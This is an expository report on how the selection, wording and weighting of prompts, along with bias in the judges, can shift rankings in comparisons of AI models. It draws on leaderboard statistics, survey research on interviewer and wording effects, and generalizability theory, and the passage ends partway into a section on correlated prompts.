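# How the choice of prompts biases comparisons of AI models

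## How a set of prompts enters a comparison of AI models

A comparison of AI models tries to establish which of two or more systems gives better or safer responses. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Nobody can test a model on everything people might ask it, so an evaluator chooses or writes a limited set of prompts, which are the questions, instructions or opening messages the models receive. The evaluator may be a person, an organisation or another model. The set is meant to represent a much larger body of possible prompts, the target population, about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. If the set over-represents questions that suit one model, that model will look better than it should, even when every response is genuine and judged fairly.

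### From prompts to a ranking

Most comparisons have four steps. The evaluator chooses prompts, the models respond, a judge (a person or another model) decides which response is better or whether each response succeeds, and the evaluator combines these decisions into a score for each model.

Two early designs got their prompts from different sources. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and human experts and language models judged the answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website where visitors type any prompt they like, read the answers of two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one.

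The simplest way to combine the decisions is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response, with a tie usually counting as half a win. This becomes awkward with dozens of models, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would have a flattering win rate. The Bradley-Terry model gets round the difficulty. It assigns each model *m* a strength ξ<sub>m</sub> and sets the probability that *m* beats another model *m′* at

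P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>ξ<sub>m′</sub> − ξ<sub>m</sub></sup>)

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually rescale these strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Small leads on that scale mean very little. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), the company behind today's version of the website, put its top two text models 7 points apart, which gave the leader an expected win rate of about 51% over the runner-up.

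The formula contains no term for the prompt. Each model has one strength, whatever mixture of questions lies behind the votes. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, make the mixture explicit. For a pair of models they define the target win rate as

μ = Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the judge prefers the model in question on prompt *x*, and p(x) is the weight of that prompt in the target population. In their illustration two equally weighted prompts, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, give a win rate of 0.75. Move nine tenths of the weight to the less favourable prompt and the win rate drops to 0.63. The values of π depend on the models and the judge. The weights p depend on the evaluator, or on the accident of who turned up to ask questions.

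### Topics, questions and words

An evaluator chooses the topics, then the questions within each topic, then the wording of each question, and any of these decisions can change the result.

Topics are the most visible of the three. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, law and software engineering. They left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing poorly in software engineering. A larger share of software tasks would presumably have shrunk its lead. Neither mix is wrong in itself, but each measures performance on a different balance of work.

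Even within a topic, evaluators can choose very different prompts. One might test coding with textbook exercises and another with obscure bugs. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, Zheng and colleagues deliberately favoured challenging questions that would tell models apart. That is a sensible way to get information from so few questions, but the gaps between models on such a set may be wider than a typical user would notice. When Chiang and colleagues picked hard prompts from their own website's traffic, the gap between proprietary and open models was wider than on MT-Bench.

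*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested the effect of wording by comparing 15 models under three versions of the instructions, from generic to specific. Individual models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but their scores changed much less. The median model's score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed separate under all three versions, and most of the changes in rank were among the models in the middle, whose scores were close together.

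A selection effect is a change in the result that comes from which topics or individual questions the evaluator chooses. A wording effect is a change that comes from how the evaluator phrases or formats the same question. The distinction is not always clear, since a more specific instruction is arguably a slightly different request.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B on 70% of coding prompts and on 40% of everyday prompts. If a share *w* of the prompts concerns coding and the rest are everyday prompts, A's overall win rate is

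0.70*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*) = 0.40 + 0.30*w*

A leads when this exceeds one half, which happens when *w* is greater than one third.

| Share of coding prompts (*w*) | A's win rate | Gap on the 400-point Bradley-Terry scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | B ahead by 28 points |
| 1/3 | 50% | none |
| 0.6 | 58% | A ahead by 56 points |

An evaluator who draws a fifth of the prompts from coding will report that model B is better, while one who draws three fifths from coding will report that model A is better, by a margin that would be a clear lead on a public leaderboard. The models' responses to each prompt, and the judgments of those responses, are the same in both reports. Each report is correct for its own mixture of prompts, so any disagreement between the evaluators is about which mixture better represents how people use the models.

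### Sampling error and bias in the judge

A larger set of prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the bias from the choice of prompts. Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from drawn these particular prompts and not others of the same kind. For a win rate near one half, the standard error with *n* independent prompts is about 0.5/√*n*, or 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and half a point with 10,000. A measured 46% is therefore compatible with a true value of 52% on 100 prompts, but not on 10,000. The evaluator with *w* = 0.2 who collects 10,000 prompts still gets about 46%, with a smaller standard error.

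*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models build interactive data dashboards, gives an idea of how quickly a ranking settles as tasks are added. It drew random subsets of its 120 tasks and compared the ranking of eight models on each subset with their ranking on the full set, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ rose from 0.81 with 25 tasks to 0.945 with 100. The second figure is somewhat inflated because any 100 of the tasks make up most of the full set. The rankings also converge on the one produced by these 120 tasks, and a different kind of task could produce a different ranking.

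The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that population. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test, so it does not correct for a test that uses the wrong kind of question.

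Bias in the judge enters at a later step. Zheng and colleagues showed language-model judges two very similar answers, then showed them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and an early version of Claude in 24%. Most judges favoured whichever answer came first. When an answer was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher in 91% of trials, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. In the worked example, faults like these would distort the 70% and the 40% but not *w*. They also need a different remedy, such as asking the judge twice with the order swapped.

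When a language model judges the answers, it follows written instructions that researchers often also call a prompt, so these are easily confused with the prompts given to the models under test. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five paraphrases of such instructions on the answers of four models. On one task, judging the correctness of answers to reading-comprehension questions, the models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between paraphrases. This large effect came from rewording the judge's instructions, not the questions that the models had to answer.

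How much each source contributes to the variance depends on the kind of test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance of average scores on two tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and wording less than 3%. On a safety test in which three language models judged the responses, differences between the judges alone made up 43.8%. Adding questions would greatly reduce the error on MMLU but leave most of it on the safety test, because error from the choice of judge does not shrink as the number of questions grows.

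### When prompts can change the order

Selection can only reverse a ranking under a particular condition. Write the score of model *m* on prompt *i* as

Y<sub>mi</sub> = μ + a<sub>m</sub> + d<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>mi</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, a<sub>m</sub> is the general strength of the model, and d<sub>i</sub> is how easy the prompt is for all models alike. The last term, g<sub>mi</sub>, is what remains: how much better or worse this model does on this prompt than its strength and the prompt's difficulty would lead one to expect. Statisticians call it the model-by-prompt interaction. Now subtract B's score from A's on the same prompt:

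Y<sub>Ai</sub> − Y<sub>Bi</sub> = (a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>) + (g<sub>Ai</sub> − g<sub>Bi</sub>)

The difficulty d<sub>i</sub> cancels out. If the interaction is zero everywhere, A's lead is the same on every prompt, so only sampling error can put B ahead. Switching to a set of prompts that is harder for all models alike lowers every score but keeps the order. (If the set is so hard that every model fails every question, the models tie.) *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on models that grade language learners' answers, uses the same reasoning to show that a grader who is equally severe on all answers shifts every score, and that only interactions change the order of the answers.

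An interaction can reverse the order of two models only if the lead changes sign from one kind of prompt to another, and often it does not. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. Its win rate was at least 50% on every topic they listed, so reweighting those topics could have changed the size of its lead but not reversed it. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues list win rates in all eight categories for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B, and the models rank in that order in every one. In DashArena, giving each topic equal weight swapped only two models whose scores already overlapped.

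Reversals become much more likely among models of similar strength. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model so that each AI model's strength varies with the features of the prompt, and two models swap ranks wherever their strengths cross. Using about 140,000 votes from Arena, it estimates that Grok-4 ranks first of ten models on prompts tagged only for "specificity", with a 95% interval containing only first place. On prompts tagged only for "problem solving", it ranks ninth, with an interval from sixth to tenth. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. However, many of the paper's other intervals cover most of the ten ranks, and real prompts tend to carry several tags, so the single-tag rankings are somewhat of an extrapolation.

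Arena's lists for 22 November 2026 contain a case close to the worked example. Across all prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,507 points and its older Opus 4.7 scored 1,501. On the list for software and IT prompts, which covers about a third of the votes, Opus 4.7 led by 1,540 to 1,534. A six-point lead amounts to a win rate of 51%, so this swap could easily be noise. In a bigger swap, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a far cheaper model from Xiaomi, trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 21 points overall but ranked 13th on software, where Fable 5.2 was not in the top fifteen. The prompts may not fully explain even this swap, because the people who ask about software also vote on the answers, so the judges change along with the questions.

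The language of prompts can affect a comparison more than their topic. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) sorted about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models by task and by language. Rankings by task were similar to the global ranking, but rankings by language differed sharply from it. Grok-4 was among the top five globally but came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had as few as 50 votes to rank dozens of models, so part of this difference must be noise. Still, an evaluator who balanced topics but not languages could miss the feature that changes the rankings more.

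### Where the problem arises

On public leaderboards the users supply the prompts, and they are not a random sample of any population. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's equivalent, lists the mix of prompts and the self-selection of users among the known limitations of its ranking. In red-teaming, where people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, the attackers usually adapt their prompts to each model. The difficulty term then no longer cancels, and a model can look safer because it met weaker attacks, even if there is no interaction between model and prompt. In debate experiments, two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one, so the verdicts depend on how hard it is to defend the true answers to the chosen questions. Survey researchers have dealt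 for decades with a similar problem called interviewer effects, the variation in answers due to who asked the questions.

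## What survey research found about interviewers, wording and the choice of questions

Survey researchers have studied how interviewers, wording and the choice of questions affect a survey's results since at least the 1940s. Survey statisticians mostly studied interviewers and wording, while experimental psychologists did more of the research on the choice of questions. Many of their findings also apply to prompts, though some need adjusting.

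### Interviewer effects

*Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how interviewers influence every stage of a survey, from who ends up in the sample and who agrees to take part to what people answer and how the organisation processes the answers. Interviewers' influence on what people answer is the closest parallel to the effect of prompts.

The usual measure of it is the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), which the statistician Leslie Kish applied to interviewers in 1962. It is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between interviewers:

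ρ = σ²<sub>a</sub> / (σ²<sub>a</sub> + σ²<sub>b</sub>)

Here σ²<sub>a</sub> is the variance between interviewers and σ²<sub>b</sub> is the variance among respondents who had the same interviewer. If ρ is zero, the choice of interviewer makes no difference to the answers.

Even a small ρ can matter a great deal, because an interviewer brings the same influence to every interview. When *k* interviewers conduct *m* interviews each, the variance of the average answer is

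σ²<sub>a</sub>/*k* + σ²<sub>b</sub>/(*km*)

More interviews by the same people shrink only the second term. Dividing the whole expression by the variance that *km* independent answers would have gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

ρ is usually low. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) gives a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Kish's two studies covered 94 survey variables and found values between 0 and 0.07. But even a ρ of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance of an average when each interviewer does 50 interviews, which makes the standard error about 40% larger.

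Any single estimate of ρ is unreliable. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, analysed nine surveys and found the estimates unstable because most of the surveys used only 30 to 40 interviewers. They had to pool results across questions and surveys to get reliable estimates. This may be why the literature disagrees about which questions are most prone to interviewer effects. Groves and Magilavy found little difference between factual and attitude questions. But according to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* (2021), a study of household surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and India, complex, sensitive and non-factual questions are more prone to them. It also cites an analysis of surveys in Kenya and Malawi in which interviewers accounted for between 3% and 25% of the variance in answers about contraceptive use.

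Analysts often ignore interviewer effects. *The anchoring method* (2022), a paper on estimating them, gives the example of a huge annual telephone survey of Americans' health. More than 1,000 manuscripts have used its data, and a 2015 review found no sign that any substantial proportion of them allowed for interviewers. The review estimated design effects of 10 or more for some state-level averages, such as self-rated health. Its fairly crude estimator may have made that figure too high, but even a much smaller design effect would make the published margins of error too narrow.

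### The same arithmetic for prompts

In a comparison of AI models, the person who writes the prompts corresponds to the interviewer, and the prompts to the interviews. One person's prompts tend to resemble each other in topic, difficulty and style, so they provide less information than the same number of prompts written by different people.

Suppose 20 authors write 50 prompts each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 290 independent ones. For a win rate near one half, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.6. The number of authors matters more than the number of prompts:

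| Authors | Prompts each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10.95 | 91 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 20 authors and this ρ, the equivalent number can never exceed 20/0.05 = 400, however many prompts each of them writes.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and it is higher than most values for survey interviewers. When the win rate is near 50%, each verdict has a variance of 0.25. Five per cent of that is 0.0125, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points between authors. A typical author's prompts would, in the long run, give a win rate about 11 points above or below the average over all authors. A spread this large seems plausible if authors pick their own topics, since moving from everyday prompts to coding prompts changed the win rate by 30 points in the previous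 section's worked example.

If the models receive separate scores rather than a joint verdict, the relevant ρ is for the difference between their scores on the same prompt, where the difficulty of an author's prompts cancels out. Kish noticed something similar in surveys, where comparisons between subgroups of respondents tended to show almost no interviewer effect. An interviewer who shifts everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount does not change the gap between, say, men and women. A ρ calculated from one model's scores could therefore be far too high for a comparison of two. It could also be too low if the authors' prompts are equally hard on average but favour different models.

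Olson and colleagues point out that interviewers' characteristics, such as age or sex, can bias answers even when ρ is small. Similarly, if all 20 prompt authors are software engineers at the same company, their prompts may be very similar and still be a poor sample of what most users ask. The design effect describes how much the result would vary with another group of authors from the same pool, but not how well that pool represents most users.

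### Interpenetrating samples

To estimate ρ, researchers have to separate the effect of the interviewers from real differences between the people they interview. They can't do this if each interviewer works in a different district, because unusual answers from one district could be due to either the residents or the interviewer.

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described his way around this problem in *Recent experiments in statistical sampling in the Indian Statistical Institute* (1946). *Experimental and Sampling Structures* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1987) recounts how he used it to survey the economic conditions of factory workers. He divided an industrial area into five subareas and drew five independent random samples within each. Each of the five interviewers worked in all five subareas, so the survey produced a separate estimate for the same population from each interviewer. Statisticians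 call samples drawn this way interpenetrating samples.

Because respondents are assigned to interviewers at random, the interviewers' groups should differ only by chance. If interviewers had no influence, the variance of their groups' averages would be about σ²<sub>b</sub>/*m*, which the researcher can calculate from the spread of answers within each group. Any variance beyond that is an estimate of σ²<sub>a</sub>. In the example with 20 prompt authors, the standard deviation of the authors' win rates would be about 7 points by chance alone and about 13 with a ρ of 0.05.

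Random assignment of respondents to interviewers can break down in practice. *The anchoring method* lists several causes, such as daytime shifts that reach more people without jobs, and supervisors who give difficult respondents to their most experienced staff. Refusals can also make interviewers' samples differ. In *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?*, West and Olson (2010) argue that some of interviewers' apparent influence on answers may come from differences in who each interviewer persuades to take part. An interviewer who is good at recruiting busy people will report different answers from other interviewers even if the questioning is neutral.

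Topics play the same role for prompt authors as districts do for interviewers. If one author writes all the legal prompts and another all the medical ones, nobody can tell whether an odd result on the legal prompts comes from the author or the topic. If several authors are randomly assigned to each topic, researchers can separate the two effects.

Fienberg and Tanur also recommend a related design for surveys that compare two versions of a questionnaire. Each interviewer should use both versions, so that differences between interviewers cancel out. When one of them proposed this at a meeting, someone in the audience objected that interviewers would mix up the forms. The US Census Bureau seems to have had a similar worry. Records survive for 15 such tests that it ran between 1957 and 1969, and in only one did the same interviewers use more than one version. For AI models, the corresponding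 design is to give every author's prompts to every model, which doesn't carry this risk of confusion.

### Wording effects

The standard way to measure the effect of wording is a split-ballot experiment. Researchers randomly divide a sample in half and ask each half a different version of the same question. Since the halves differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers is very likely due to the wording.

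In the best-known example, which Donald Rugg published in 1941, half of a sample of Americans were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Logically, not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, but 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them, according to *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column by Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic also mentions the possibility that people without strong opinions say no to both versions.

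The effect has held up reasonably well. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and reported it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, note that a later project found it again in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages, though with convenience samples. One exception is a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist, in which 34% would forbid the speech and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic adds that double-digit wording effects are unusual, so the famous examples exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording.

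A question's wording can bias comparisons between groups if it affects some groups more than others. In another experiment, in 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should be "allowed to speak". Support was 65.8% with that wording and 71.7% with "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries, which included Denmark and France.

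So the measured gap in tolerance between the United States and Denmark could depend on whether the question contained the word "freedom". Country and wording interact here in the same way as model and prompt in the previous section. Silber and colleagues think the effect depends on how much a national culture values freedom, which they measured with survey data and the lyrics of national anthems. That explanation is rather speculative with only eleven countries, but the difference between countries matters for this report whatever its cause.

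The order of questions matters too. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that communist reporters should be allowed into the United States. Among people who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73% did. This is one of the largest effects in the literature, but it was harder to reproduce than the difference between "forbid" and "allow". Only 36% of later attempts found a significant effect individually, although the combined result was significant.

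### The choice of questions

Split-ballot experiments compare versions of one question, so they don't show what would have happened if the researchers had asked about something else. Psychologists face the same issue when they select words, pictures or stories to represent a wider category.

The psychologist Herbert Clark named the usual mistake in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and tests 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. A standard test shows that they recognised the nouns faster, by more than chance differences between people could explain. Other people would probably also be faster on *these* nouns, but the experimenter may have picked 20 easy ones, so the result doesn't show that people recognise nouns in general faster. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed, as if they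 were the only ones of interest, and then draw a conclusion about the whole language.

Clark's remedy was to treat the words as a random sample too. He proposed a test that combines two ordinary F statistics, which compare the size of an effect with the background variation. F<sub>1</sub> uses the variation between people, and F<sub>2</sub> uses the variation between words:

min F′ = F<sub>1</sub>F<sub>2</sub> / (F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub>)

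If F<sub>1</sub> is 20 and F<sub>2</sub> is 3, min F′ is only 2.6, well below the value of about 4 that such an experiment would normally need. The result is very consistent across people but not across words, so it may well disappear with different words.

Nearly forty years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny found that social psychologists were still mostly ignoring the problem. In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), they discuss studies in which participants respond to photographs of Black and white faces. If there are only a few photographs of each group, an accidental difference between the two sets, such as how friendly the faces look, can be mistaken for an effect of race. With *q* photographs per group, such accidental differences add a variance of 2σ²<sub>s</sub>/*q* to the difference between the groups, where σ²<sub>s</sub> is the variance between photographs.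 Adding participants does not reduce this variance. It makes the measurement of the accidental difference more precise, so an analysis that omits the term becomes more likely to report a false effect. They recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli at the same time.

For AI models, the corresponding term is the model-by-prompt interaction. If this interaction has variance σ²<sub>g</sub> for each model and is independent between models, the choice of *q* prompts adds 2σ²<sub>g</sub>/*q* to the variance of one model's lead over another. Running each prompt more times or hiring more judges does not reduce this term. Messing therefore treats test questions and their wordings as random, so that the results also apply to questions and wordings the evaluator could have drawn but didn't. Treating the prompts as fixed is also legitimate, but it gives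 only benchmark accuracy in the sense of the previous section.

*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy et al., 2020) measured how much results vary when researchers choose study materials independently. Fifteen research teams designed studies of the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition, without seeing each other's work. The researchers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants, in two samples, to one version of each study. For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the estimates ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The combined results from all versions supported two of the hypotheses but not the other three.

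This is probably the closest precedent for what happens when different evaluators write prompts for the same comparison. Sampling error cannot explain significant effects in both directions, and the teams' skill explained almost none of the variation. Each team working alone could have reported a clear finding in good faith. The result has two limits as a precedent. Some teams may have understood the hypothesis differently and so tested slightly different claims. Results also reverse more easily when the average effect is near zero, just as two models swap places more easily when they are about equally strong. Landy and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt a narrow lead based on one team's prompts, but much less reason to doubt a wide one.

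### Generalizability theory

Interviewers, wordings and questions can all affect the same result, so it helps to have a method that handles them together. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed one, generalizability theory, for educational testing. Its starting question is how well a score from one set of conditions predicts the scores that other, equally acceptable conditions would have given.

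The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, which is usually students in educational testing and is models in this case. The researcher then decides which conditions, called facets, could reasonably have been different. In a comparison of models, these might be the prompts, their authors, their wordings and the judges. A first study, the G-study, varies the facets and estimates how much variance comes from each. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with twice as many authors and half as many prompts.

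For a ranking, the relevant measure is the generalizability coefficient:

E = σ²<sub>models</sub> / (σ²<sub>models</sub> + σ²<sub>error</sub>)

The coefficient's numerator is the variance of the models' true average scores. The error term includes only the sources of variation that can change the order of the models, each divided by the number of conditions the evaluator averages over. A coefficient of 1 means a new set of conditions would give the same ranking, and a coefficient near 0 means the ranking depends mostly on which conditions happened to be used.

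Suppose, for illustration, that the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 2 points, so that σ²<sub>models</sub> is 4, and that the interaction between model and prompt has a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 400). With 100 prompts, the error variance is 400/100 = 4 and the coefficient is 0.5. With 900 prompts, the coefficient is 0.9. Now suppose that authors also differ in which models their prompts favour, with a variance of 9. If one author writes all 900 prompts, the coefficient falls to 0.30. If nine authors write 100 each, it is 0.73. An evaluator who considered only the number of prompts would judge these two designs equally good.

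Agreement between repeated runs can be just as misleading. In simulated data from the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, agreement was about 0.93 when the same model graded the same answers five times with the same instructions. But the generalizability coefficient for one such set of grades was only 0.74, because other instructions and models would have ranked the answers differently. The repeated runs could not show this because they all used the same instructions and model.

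The theory estimates only how far results agree across the conditions the researcher chose to include, so a flaw common to all of them counts as agreement. The tutorial's simulated graders all rewarded longer answers, which made the grades look *more* generalizable.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

In some ways AI models are much easier to study than people. Nobody can put both the "forbid" and the "allow" version to the same person and expect independent answers, because the person will notice the connection. Survey researchers who repeat an interview have the same trouble, since respondents remember what they said the first time. That is why they compare random halves of a sample. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier questions, so an evaluator can give every model every prompt in every wording, as many times as the budget allows. This removes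 the effects of question order, at least between conversations, and lets the difficulty of the prompts cancel out. A crossed design of this kind would be very hard to carry out with human respondents and costs little with models. (A model may still have seen a published prompt in its training data, and fresh conversations do nothing about that.)

In other respects the problem is worse for prompts than for surveys. Survey organisations train interviewers to read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up without steering the respondent. Olson and colleagues note that training and monitoring vary widely and that interviewers often depart from the script on difficult or sensitive questions. Still, prompt authors decide what their questions are about, which interviewers in a standardised survey do not. The low values of ρ in surveys come from people who were trying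 to ask identical questions, so there is little reason to expect equally low values from people who write their own. The teams in Landy and colleagues' study were in a position much closer to that of prompt authors, and their results varied far more than interviewer effects usually do.

An interviewer who reacts to the answers ends up asking different people different questions, so their answers are no longer directly comparable. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained programs to detect depression from transcripts of semi-structured clinical interviews. Programs that saw only the interviewer's side often did as well as programs that saw only the patient's, apparently because they picked up on certain scripted questions and follow-ups, such as whether the person still goes to therapy. The results were less consistent on data held back for the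 final test, where the patient's side was clearly more informative in one case. AI models' answers also stop being directly comparable when an evaluator holds a long conversation with each model, or keeps changing an attack until it works.

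## Deciding which prompts a comparison stands for and how to weight them

An evaluator's first decision, before writing or collecting any prompts, is which prompts the result should apply to and how much each kind should count. This decision defines the estimand, the quantity the comparison is meant to estimate, by setting the weights p(x) in the first section's formula for the target win rate. If the evaluator skips it and takes a plain average, every prompt counts equally, so each kind of prompt is weighted by whatever share of the set it happens to make up.

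### Three possible targets

The most obvious choice is to have a comparison represent the prompts users send, in the proportions they send them. A company that wants a model for its help desk has good reason to count common questions more, since more customers depend on the answers. But these proportions are hard to find out. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that software and AI made up about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. These prompts all came from one website's visitors, and a hospital or a school would presumably see a very different mixture.

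A second target is even coverage of a list of skills. It suits a developer looking for weaknesses, or a buyer who doesn't yet know how people will use the model, because it gives rare skills enough weight to show up in the result. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) similarly argues that when the intended use is unknown, weighting the whole range of difficulty equally avoids favouring any part of it.

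However, whether a weighting is even depends on how the evaluator lists the skills. Listing Python, SQL and web design as three skills gives programming three times the weight it would have as one skill. Skills with different names can also overlap. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard and estimated that they carry only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, so averaging all six equally counts what those two have in common about twice.

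The third target is the hardest or most harmful cases. One dangerous answer about a drug dose can matter more than a thousand slightly clumsy emails, so an evaluator might weight each kind of prompt by its frequency multiplied by the cost of a bad answer, or look only at the costly kinds. Hard prompts are also useful when all the models handle ordinary ones well. Hard and harmful are different things, though, and an evaluator has to say which one the comparison is about. (For deliberate attacks, someone also has to decide which harmful goals to include, which the section on red-teaming takes up.)

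An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that 90% of an organisation's prompts are everyday questions, 9% ask for data analysis and 1% concern medical emergencies. Three models give a good answer to these shares of each kind:

| Model | Everyday | Data analysis | Emergencies | Average weighted by use | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 60% | 92.4% | 75.0% |
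| B | 90% | 90% | 70% | 89.8% | 83.3% |
| C | 85% | 70% | 90% | 83.7% | 81.7% |

Model A is best for the typical user, B has the best equally weighted average, and C is best in emergencies. Evaluators who agreed on every number in the first three columns could still recommend different models, because they would be answering different questions.

Changing the target often doesn't change how the models rank. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU under three sets of weights: equal weight for each subject, equal weight for each question, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed, but the ranking didn't. The leader was always about 10 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, a gap that a modest reweighting is unlikely to close. All three targets also drew on the same exam subjects, so this was a milder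 test than switching from everyday questions to emergencies.

### Why repeated prompts count many times

In a plain average of *n* prompts, each prompt has a weight of 1/*n*, so *k* copies of one prompt have a combined weight of *k*/*n*. Suppose model A beats model B on 275 of 500 prompts and loses on the other 225. If someone adds 50 copies of one of the prompts that A lost, the score becomes 275 to 275, even though the copies provide no new information about either model.

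Prompts that are merely similar have the same effect if the models do about equally well on them. The previous section showed that similar prompts make a result less precise, but they can also bias it by giving one skill a larger share of the total than the evaluator intended.

Repetition of the same question is probably a minor problem on large leaderboards. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular trick question, and warn that such repetition can distort rankings. But 205 votes are about 0.15% of their data, so this question alone could hardly change a model's ranking. The 30% of prompts about software and AI have much more influence.

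Repetition matters more when the list is short, as when an evaluator averages a few dozen benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested the effect of repeating a benchmark in such a list. With equal weights, complete copies moved models by an average of 1.04 places in the ranking. A method that gives less weight to benchmarks with many close neighbours reduced this to 0.22 places.

Whether repetition is a fault depends on what the comparison is meant to represent. If thousands of customers ask how to reset a password, a comparison weighted by use should count that question thousands of times, while one meant to cover different questions evenly should count it once.

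### An early study of correlated prompts

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in four benchmarks: ANLI and HellaSwag (both inference), CommonsenseQA, and CNN/Daily Mail (news summarisation). It compared 8 to 14 models on each. The models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, so the specific rankings are only of historical interest.

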